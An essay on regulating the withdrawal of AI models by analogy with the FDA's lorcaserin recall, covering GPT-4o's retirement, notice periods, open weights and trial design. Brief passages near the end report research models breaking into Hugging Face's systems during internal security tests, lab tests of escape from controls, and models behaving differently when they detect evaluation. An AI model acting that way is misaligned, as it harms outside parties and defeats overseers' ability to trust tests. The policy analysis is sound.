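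Eisai (2020) consulted the FDA and ran an expanded access programme, which supplies an unapproved treatment outside an ordinary trial. The programme accepted people with Dravet syndrome or other hard-to-treat epilepsies, but only if a doctor had prescribed them lorcaserin before the withdrawal. Each patient's doctor judged whether continuing treatment made sense, and Eisai collected data on seizures and safety.

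In September 2020, Eisai also announced a randomised trial to test whether lorcaserin reduced convulsive seizures in Dravet syndrome. Participants would add lorcaserin or a placebo to their existing medicines for 14 weeks, and then everyone would get lorcaserin for another 12. Eisai wanted 58 participants but enrolled only 28, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study of Lorcaserin as Adjunctive Treatment in Participants With Dravet Syndrome*, a copy of the federal registry entry.

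Eisai ended both the trial and the access programme in late 2024. Meglio (2024) reported in *Eisai Closes Door on Lorcaserin Program for Dravet Syndrome* that patients had to stop the drug by October and could not get it afterwards. The company told Fierce Pharma that it had struggled to recruit participants and that the decision was unrelated to safety. Many patients had started taking a rival drug, fenfluramine, which the FDA approved for Dravet syndrome in 2020. Fenfluramine had previously been sold as a diet drug, but left the market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

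Both drugs show how much the balance of benefit and risk depends on who uses a product. To qualify for Eisai's trial, patients needed at least four convulsive seizures every four weeks, or 52 a year. If lorcaserin halved that number for patients at the minimum, and the FDA's estimate of one extra cancer per 470 people treated for a year applied to them, there would be about 12,000 fewer seizures for each extra cancer. Among dieters, the same cancer risk came with an average weight loss of two or three kilograms.

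The trial was too small to establish whether lorcaserin worked that well. The cancer estimate also applies poorly to children, because it comes from people with a median age of 64. Children rarely get cancer, so the same relative increase would cause fewer extra cases among them, although some might take the drug for decades.

An AI model can also help some users and harm others. A companion chatbot might make some teenagers dependent but be the only one that a disabled user finds easy to talk to. The developer could withdraw it from general use and let existing users with a particular need apply to keep it. As in the Dravet programme, somebody outside the company should assess the need, and the developer should keep collecting safety data.

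### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that people lost the old model as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts.

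Many users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. On 12 August he announced its return for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

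The protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai concluded that the loss of choice had helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest, though the posts can show only a correlation between the two.

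Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Very few of the posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

Neither study can show how typical these feelings were. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who join a campaign to save a model are likely to be unusually fond of it.

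On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users just fifteen days' notice. OpenAI pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But it had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so the share was probably higher among people who could choose it. ChatGPT also has so many users that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

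In its January announcement, OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4o because of low use and better replacements, and did not cite safety. But in an August 2025 post that Willison quotes, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Readers of the announcement could not tell whether those failures had influenced the decision.

A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons should state those reasons. Users who think a favourite product is being withdrawn to cut costs will look for another way to use it. Other companies' apps could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API (its programming interface), and Willison had predicted in August that some users would move to such apps.

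Protest is also hard to interpret when the suspected harm is dependence. A person who can't bear to lose a chatbot may have benefited greatly from it, come to rely on it too much, or both. OpenAI could reasonably restore GPT-4o because people wanted it, but popularity alone would be a bad reason to bring back a model withdrawn for safety.

### How much notice to give

Developers usually retire models to free computing capacity for newer ones, and their policies let customers plan for this. The minimum periods below for software customers come from OpenAI's current API policy and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI gave the ChatGPT periods for particular models, two of them in its *Model Release Notes*.

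| Model or service | Notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI API, specialised versions and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI API, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o (2026) | 15 days |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 (2026) | 30 days |
| ChatGPT, o3 (2026) | 90 days |

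API customers generally get more time than ChatGPT users. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after removing it from ChatGPT. It gave three months' notice of that date, although its current policy promises six for generally available models.

These periods are far too long for a model that is hurting people, and OpenAI's policy allows faster action when safety requires it. In the invented example from the previous section, a new chatbot version was affecting an estimated 6,750 extra people a week. At that rate, it would affect about 175,000 extra people during six months' notice, compared with 13,500 during two weeks'.

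A model version is easiest to withdraw quickly when it is new. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Few customers would have had time to build anything around that version.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was even more abrupt. The government's order arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday, three days after the models' release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

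Anthropic said that the order did not explain the security concern in detail and objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Hacker News (2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused the company of refusing to fix the jailbreak and putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Customers had little evidence to judge who was right. The FDA, by contrast, published the number of cancers in each trial group when it asked for lorcaserin's withdrawal.

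Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that some Mythos 5 users regained access before Fable 5 users did, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defending computer systems, and on 26 June the government approved access for a set of American organisations. As with the Dravet patients, a product withdrawn from general use remained acceptable for a small, identified group.

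### Moving users and business customers

A chatbot's developer can move every user to another version overnight. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it automatically switched old conversations to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It did the same for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for particular tasks. This keeps the service running, but users may not realise that a different model is answering them. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic currently sends it to an older model but avoids this problem by telling the user.

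The replacement must also not cause the harm that led to the withdrawal. OpenAI made the change from GPT-4o easier to accept by using feedback from the model's admirers to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and by giving users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm model. If a developer withdrew a model for encouraging dependence, a replacement that copied its warmth could encourage dependence too.

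Businesses need more help because their software may depend on how a particular model behaves. A new model might phrase an answer differently and break a program that expects the old format, or it might make different mistakes on medical records. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their usage broken down by model, so they can find any software still calling the old model.

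Requests to a retired Claude model fail. This makes the withdrawal hard to miss, but it could stop a hospital's software during the working day. Customers that run essential services should keep a second model tested and ready, because a safety withdrawal may leave no time to choose one.

Notice of a withdrawal can also fail to reach users. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates. A developer withdrawing a harmful model would need such partners to agree to stop offering it at the same time. The FDA relied on doctors to contact patients, and an AI developer would similarly rely on business customers to inform their own users, whose names the developer may not know.

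Exceptions for businesses need limits too. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than everyone else. It may also sell some developers dedicated capacity to run a model after its API shutdown date. These arrangements are harmless when a model is merely old, but after a safety withdrawal, customers should not qualify for an exception just because they are willing to pay.

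### Keeping the model and its records

A developer should stop offering a harmful model but keep a copy of it. If people report a new kind of harm two years later, researchers will need that copy to find out how the model behaved. They may also want to use it to test whether a proposed fix would have worked.

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also writes a report on each retired model's deployment, which includes an interview with the model about its development and use. Anthropic does this partly because it is uncertain whether models have interests that matter morally.

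Storing weights is cheap. Those of Mistral Small 4, a 119-billion-parameter model, take up 242 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*). Keeping a model running for the public costs more, and Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It has nonetheless kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users since retiring it in January 2026, and offers API access on request (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Researchers could use the same kind of arrangement, under tighter controls, to study a model withdrawn for safety.

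On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed from its API the model name that had pointed to the latest version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Wu found that the most recent fixed version still available there dated from November 2024, so outside researchers couldn't use the API to examine the later version that people had been defending.

The weights alone would not reproduce what users experienced, because ChatGPT's answers also depended on its standing instructions, its filters and, from September 2025, a system that could move sensitive conversations to another model. A developer should save all of these with their dates, and record who used which version and for how long.

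Conversations are harder to keep because they are private. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, but 30 days is too short for a harm that takes a year to appear. One compromise would be to keep usage dates and test results for everyone, but full conversations only for people who agree.

### Telling people who may have been harmed

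A developer can in some ways reach people more easily than the FDA can, because it usually has an account and an email address for each user. It can write to everyone who used the withdrawn version, explain the suspected harm plainly and describe when to seek help. It should also tell people in a trial or holdback group which version they had, as the men in the cocaine study learned which pills they had taken.

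A general notice to all users, with an easy way to reach a trained person, is safer in most cases than messages to particular people. An email suggesting that a user may be delusional could frighten a healthy person or feed the suspicions of an ill one, and someone else might read it. If a conversation points to immediate danger, the developer should not wait for the general notice.

Screening everyone would face the same difficulty as cancer screening after lorcaserin. Suppose a version had left 0.15% of its users with a serious mental health problem, and the developer sent a questionnaire to a million users. If everyone replied, and the questionnaire caught 90% of those affected but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 1,350 people who needed help and almost 50,000 who did not. Sending it only to the heaviest users would help if the harm were concentrated among them.

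### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works fully for open weights. Anyone can download Mistral Small 4 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and run it on their own computers. The French company Mistral released it in March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows anyone to use, change and share it. Mistral cannot switch off downloaded copies or revoke the licence over a safety problem. A patient's leftover lorcaserin would run out within weeks, but people can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely.

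The copies also spread to places the developer can't see. The Decoder reported that Mistral offered its earlier Mistral 3 models through Hugging Face, Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, IBM and Together AI. People can retrain a downloaded model, compress it to run on a smaller machine and publish the result under another name.

A developer can still post a warning wherever it published the model, release a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. Hosts could search for exact copies by their digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the weights produces a different code, so to find modified copies hosts would also need records of which models derive from which.

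Regulators could require businesses that run copies of a model for other people to record which model they use, subscribe to safety warnings and stop offering a withdrawn model by a set date. The government register that McKernon and colleagues proposed would make these requirements easier to enforce if a regulator could also remove models from it.

How much these steps achieve depends on the harm. If a model makes people dependent on it, most of those affected may be using it through an app or a cloud service, and a company that wants to stay in business has good reason to obey a withdrawal order. If the danger is that the model helps someone build a weapon, one private copy is enough to do that, and its owner will ignore the warning.

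A developer can reduce the first kind of risk by offering a model only on its own servers, with a holdback group, for several months before publishing the weights. Tests for the second kind have to come before anyone outside can download the model.

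## Where the comparison between drugs and AI models fails

People who argue about whether to regulate AI like medicine often have different stages of drug regulation in mind. Critics mostly object to approval before sale. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who had said the government might hold back advanced models until they were "proven safe". The article argues that caution can cause deaths, and gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. Americans waited three years longer than Europeans for it, and the FDA took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure.

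Defenders of the comparison focus more on what happens after a drug goes on sale. Williams and Scurrell consider monitoring drugs in use the closest analogue to tracking harms that build up over months of talking to an AI. *Beyond Training* recommends the same approach because it covers a system as people use it, rather than as it was when a regulator approved it. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, takes a middle position. It draws lessons from the FDA's history but does not treat it as a plan to follow.

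Patients could buy lorcaserin throughout its heart trial, so the argument about delay is weak against a required study of a product already in use. Other objections are more fundamental because, if they are right, a trial of an AI model may not produce useful evidence at all.

### A product that keeps changing

Everyone who took lorcaserin in CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 took the same molecule, so the FDA could add up cancers across 12,000 people and four and a half years. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that drug regulation depends on having a fixed unit like this. AI has no obvious equivalent. Developers retrain their models, and business customers add their own instructions, connect the models to other software or train them further on their own data. Any of these changes can alter the risks, so a regulator that learns of harm from one version can't be sure the finding applies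 to the next. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) raised a similar problem with medical AI, which may update itself after a trial has ended.

An AI model can also be easier to repair than a drug. Eisai could not remove lorcaserin's suspected cancer risk and keep its effect on appetite, because changing the molecule would have made it a different drug. An AI developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or block one kind of use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a developer can fix a fault in a week, withdrawing the whole model may seem excessive.

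But a repaired version is one more new version, and the developer has to test it like any other.

Results from earlier versions still have some value. Suppose a developer tests six successive versions of a chatbot against the same older model, with new users each time. On average, the rate of some harm is 9% higher on the new versions. Each test has a standard error of 0.065 on the log scale, so a typical result has a confidence interval from 4% lower to 24% higher and proves little. Suppose also that the true effects of the versions vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the average is then:

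√((0.065² + 0.05²) / 6) ≈ 0.033

The confidence interval for the average runs from 2% to 16% higher. The developer has good evidence that these models tend to cause the harm, although it could not have shown this for most of them separately. It knows less about the seventh version, whose effect could plausibly be from 3% lower to 23% higher. These results are a reason to test the seventh version, and perhaps to look for a cause that all six shared.

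### Models that last for months

Frequent replacement is a greater problem when a harm takes years to appear. The gap in cancers between the lorcaserin and placebo groups widened over a trial with a median follow-up of 3.3 years. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give these dates for Claude Opus, one of the company's lines of models:

| Version | Release date | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|
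| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 60 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | |

At that pace, a person followed for 3.3 years would see about 20 versions. OpenAI has moved at a similar speed. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 in between. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release in November 2025.

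Old model versions do not stay available for comparison. Anthropic says it has deprecated most models about a year after release, which means telling customers to switch models and setting a retirement date. Claude 3 Haiku lasted about 25 months, the longest of any retired Claude model with a release date in its name. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for continuing studies. A three-year trial that used one old version as its comparison would need a special agreement to keep that version running.

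Medical research already shows the effects of this mismatch. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications on language models in medicine. Among the randomised trials that named a model, the typical one appeared 21 months after that model's release, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Half of these trials did not say precisely which version they had tested.

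Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute trials' use of outdated models to researchers' choice of model, rather than to the slowness of trials. About 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. Among studies of families still in development, randomised trials used models about as recent as other studies did. Only 22 trials were in that subgroup, so this is weak evidence that trials can keep up with AI development. Most of these trials also measured how well a model performs, which takes less time than measuring harm that develops slowly in its users.

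To study harms that develop slowly, researchers could assign people to a service or a model family instead of a specific model version. For example, one group might use a companion chatbot with long-term memory for two years while a second group uses the same chatbot without that memory, with both groups receiving every update. Bin Tareaf and colleagues similarly suggest treating the model as a replaceable part of a trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for trials in which developers may update a model under the trial's rules.

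Unlike CAMELLIA-TIMI 61, such a trial would show what happens to people who use a service for two years while its developer keeps changing it, which is how most people use AI. If it found harm, it would not show which version caused it. To learn more about individual updates, the researchers could randomly choose half of each group to receive every update a few weeks late, although this would reveal only effects that appear within those weeks.

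Some people would also switch to the other group's service. If a fifth of each group did so from the start, the measured difference would shrink to 60% of its true size (0.8 − 0.2), and the trial would need almost three times as many people. A large developer could afford that, but a university probably could not.

By the time the trial results arrived, the developer could say that it had long since replaced the models tested. A regulator's response would depend on what the versions had in common. If harm persisted through a dozen updates, the likely cause is a feature the updates left unchanged, such as long-term memory, a warm manner or notifications that bring people back. A regulator could reasonably restrict that feature until the developer produced evidence that the current version was different. AI trials would keep the lorcaserin trial's long follow-up and its practice of analysing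 all participants in their original groups, but regulators might withdraw a feature rather than a product.

### People who never use the product

One person taking lorcaserin does not change a neighbour's risk of cancer. Trials normally rely on this kind of independence, because the placebo group shows what would happen without the drug only if other people's treatment doesn't affect it. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference".

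Drug trials monitor the people who take the drug, but AI often harms people who aren't the ones using it. Williams and Scurrell describe a finance employee who transferred $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of colleagues. They also cite allegations that an insurer used predictive algorithms to deny care to elderly patients after hospital treatment. A trial that monitored only the users, in these cases the fraudster and the insurer's staff, might have recorded that they were satisfied with the product and missed the harm to others.

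Suppose that a company gives an AI assistant to half the staff in some of its offices. The assistant sometimes puts false information into shared files, which everyone in the office then relies on. The table shows the share of staff who make a serious mistake each month:

| Office | Staff with the assistant | Staff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the assistant | | 8% |
| Half the staff have it | 12% | 12% |
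| Everyone has it | 16% | |

A trial conducted only in the mixed offices would find a rate of 12% in both groups and detect no harm, even though the assistant has raised the rate for everyone there from 8% to 12%. The comparison group was harmed too, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the assistant.

The same problem can make a benefit look larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them, chosen at random, get help from an AI. If the people with help win 70 of the jobs and the others win 30, the AI will appear to raise the chance of getting a job from 6% to 14%. But there are only 100 jobs, so if everyone had the AI, the average chance would still be 10%.

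Researchers can measure much of the missing effect by randomising whole groups instead of individuals. In the office example, they would randomly choose some offices where nobody gets the assistant, some where half the staff do and some where everyone does. They could then compare people without the assistant in the first two kinds of office, and would find the harm to non-users of 4 percentage points. Medical researchers have long randomised entire villages in vaccine trials, because vaccines can protect people who never had the injection. This part of the objection therefore applies to the usual trials of diet drugs, but not to randomised trials in general.

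Assigning whole groups, such as offices, takes many more people than assigning individuals. To detect a rise from 8% to 12% with 90% power, a trial that assigned individuals would need about 1,180 people in each arm, provided that no one's assignment affected anyone else's outcome. If the trial instead assigned offices of 100 staff, and the correlation between outcomes within an office was 0.05, it would need about 7,000 people, or 70 offices, in each arm. A large employer or school system might be able to run a trial of that size.

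The groups also have to be fairly separate. Students at different schools in one town share gossip and social media, and offices of one company share files. For public debate, the smallest separate unit may be a whole country, and even then people read news from other countries. Nobody can randomly assign enough countries to different AI models to learn whether the models mislead voters. Researchers have to compare places that adopted AI at different times, which gives less certain evidence.

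Monitoring also has to cover people who don't use the model themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data available after release into three kinds, covering where businesses have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents occur. A developer holds much of the usage data, but an elderly patient who has lost insurance cover after a decision involving a model appears only in the incident data, and only if somebody reports it. The FDA accepts reports of side effects directly from patients and doctors. An AI regulator would need to accept reports from anyone affected, including people who don't know which model was involved.

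### Disasters too rare to count

A heart trial relies on waiting for participants to have heart attacks. This is acceptable because each one is a limited harm that would often have happened anyway, and because a few hundred are enough for an answer. Waiting would not be acceptable if the feared event were a pandemic started with a model's help, because even one would do far too much harm.

Even smaller disasters are hard to rule out with a trial. When no event occurs among n people, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. A trial of a million users with no such event therefore could not rule out a risk of up to three in a million. Among 900 million users, that would mean up to 2,700 events over a period as long as the trial.

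Deliberate misuse is even harder to study with random assignment. A trial estimates the average effect on the people in it, but the damage from misuse may come from a handful of determined people who would not volunteer. Even if researchers assigned one of them to the safer version, that person could open another account or use a different company's model.

Harms from AI models are also harder to anticipate than harms from drugs. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. They have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate how often it happens and what follows. With the most advanced AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Tests built around known scenarios can give false comfort. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but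 did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

An AI model can do damage before it has any users, while still inside the company that built it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model meant only for internal use was mainly responsible, so a trial with users could not have given warning.

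For these dangers, the relevant part of the lorcaserin case is its beginning, when the FDA refused in 2010 to approve the drug because of tumours in rats, without waiting for patients to fall ill. Laboratory tests of whether a model can help with a weapon, or escape the controls around it, serve the same purpose. Drug regulation also applies before a product is sold, since American companies must register a drug with the FDA before they test it on people. A regulator could similarly require developers to register their most capable internal models, as long as it had staff able to judge the developers' reports.

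An AI model may behave differently in a laboratory test if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a rat's tumours don't depend on whether the rat is in a study. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how this can cause errors in both directions. A model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has recognised that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

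How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often models complied with requests when they did and did not appear to be under observation. Only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1%. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved little differently when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. These results are fairly reassuring about most current models, but a regulator deciding on a particular model needs to know whether it is one of the exceptions.

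A randomised release to real users has an advantage here because the conversations contain no artificial test for the model to detect. It can't measure catastrophic risks, but it can check whether a model is as polite and careful with the public as it was in the laboratory. Evaluators can then use incidents to improve the laboratory tests. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives an example from medicine, where reports in an FDA database showed that some devices failed more often for patients of certain races. Officials used the finding in new guidance on whom to include in pre-approval trials.

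### Benefits with no common measure

Lorcaserin had one approved purpose, so the FDA could compare a few kilograms of weight loss with a possible cancer risk. A general-purpose model has no single main benefit, and an average benefit across all its users would describe hardly any of them. The same chatbot may help one person write a funeral speech and another find a software bug, while a third talks to it every night and becomes more isolated. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in 2025 after some subscribers said they needed more time to move particular tasks, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model.

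The variety is a good argument for narrower action. If a model is harmful mainly as a late-night companion, the developer can restrict long emotional conversations without affecting software engineers. But regulators need to know where a harm occurs before they can restrict it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals monitor general-purpose models by capability, because the older practice of monitoring one model for one task no longer suits them. A hospital could then check how well a model summarises text across every department that uses it for that purpose.

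Someone will still have to compare unlike benefits, and they will have a lot of discretion. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and that the danger is particularly high because AI produces speech. This is a serious worry, and it applies to withdrawal as much as to approval. Written criteria would help, because a regulator that had published its thresholds and the evidence behind a decision would find it harder to hide a political motive.

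Deciding whether to withdraw an AI model is also harder because its users may switch to a worse one. They can open a rival's app within a minute or download open weights, whereas patients who lost access to lorcaserin could ask a doctor about a few other drugs, all of which the FDA had reviewed.

In the hypothetical case of a chatbot with 50 million weekly users, the new version was affecting an estimated 6,750 extra people a week. If the developer returned everyone to the earlier version, and 40% of users left in annoyance for a rival whose chatbot raises the rate of harm by twice as much, the rival would cause 6,750 × 0.4 × 2 = 5,400 extra cases a week. The rollback would then prevent only 1,350 cases a week, and it would prevent none if half the users left.

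Developers could excuse almost anything by arguing that users would switch to something worse, so the argument needs evidence. A developer could first withdraw the product from a random sample of users and record what they use instead, much as Zhao and colleagues blocked AI services for volunteers and tracked their behaviour. If most people return to the earlier version or close the app, the argument fails. If they move to something worse, a regulator should examine the rival products too. The FDA's practice of judging one product at a time suits AI poorly in this respect, and a rule covering a type of feature across all large chatbots might do more good than a withdrawal order against one of them.

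*You can't recall AI like a defective drug* claims in its title that nobody can recall AI at all. This is true of open-weight models but mostly false of models that run on a developer's own servers.

### Where AI is easier to study than a drug

A large chatbot company could assign a million users to two versions in an afternoon, whereas the lorcaserin investigators needed 473 sites to enrol 12,000 people. The company can therefore detect differences in common harms that are too small for any affordable drug trial to detect. It could also study teenagers or people over 65 separately, which is hard in most drug trials because they include too few people in such groups.

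Records of use are also more detailed for AI models than for drugs. In a drug trial, investigators mostly depend on participants to say whether they took their pills, whereas a developer knows which version of a model each person used, when and for how long. Researchers can use these records to study whether harm grows with use, provided they also randomly vary the amount or kind of use.

AI developers can also take a message that a user sent to the new version of a model, send it to the old version and compare the replies. Because both versions receive identical messages, differences between users don't affect the comparison. A drug trial can't compare cancer outcomes this way, because the same person can't be in both the lorcaserin group and the placebo group over the same three years. The method is good for finding flattery or dangerous advice. It is less useful over a long conversation,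 because a different first reply would have led the user to write something else, and it can't show what happened to the user afterwards.

Causes are also easier to isolate in AI models than in drugs. The FDA never learned how lorcaserin might cause cancer, and a chemist could not have removed one suspected mechanism to find out. Developers can change one part of a model's training or instructions and leave the rest as it was, as Kirk and colleagues did when they varied only the warmth of a chatbot. If harm falls when researchers remove the suspected cause and returns when they restore it, the evidence is much stronger than a difference in harm between two versions that vary in many ways. For a serious harm, restoring the cause would be unethical outside a simulation.

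Rolling back a model should require weaker evidence than withdrawing a drug. Lorcaserin's withdrawal was in practice permanent, but a developer can restore a model within days if the alarm was false.

Few organisations make much use of these advantages. Williams and Scurrell cite figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their deployed AI systems, and that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. Of the medical publications that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, 2.5% reported a randomised, controlled or prospective study, as did 0.7% of those on safety guardrails.
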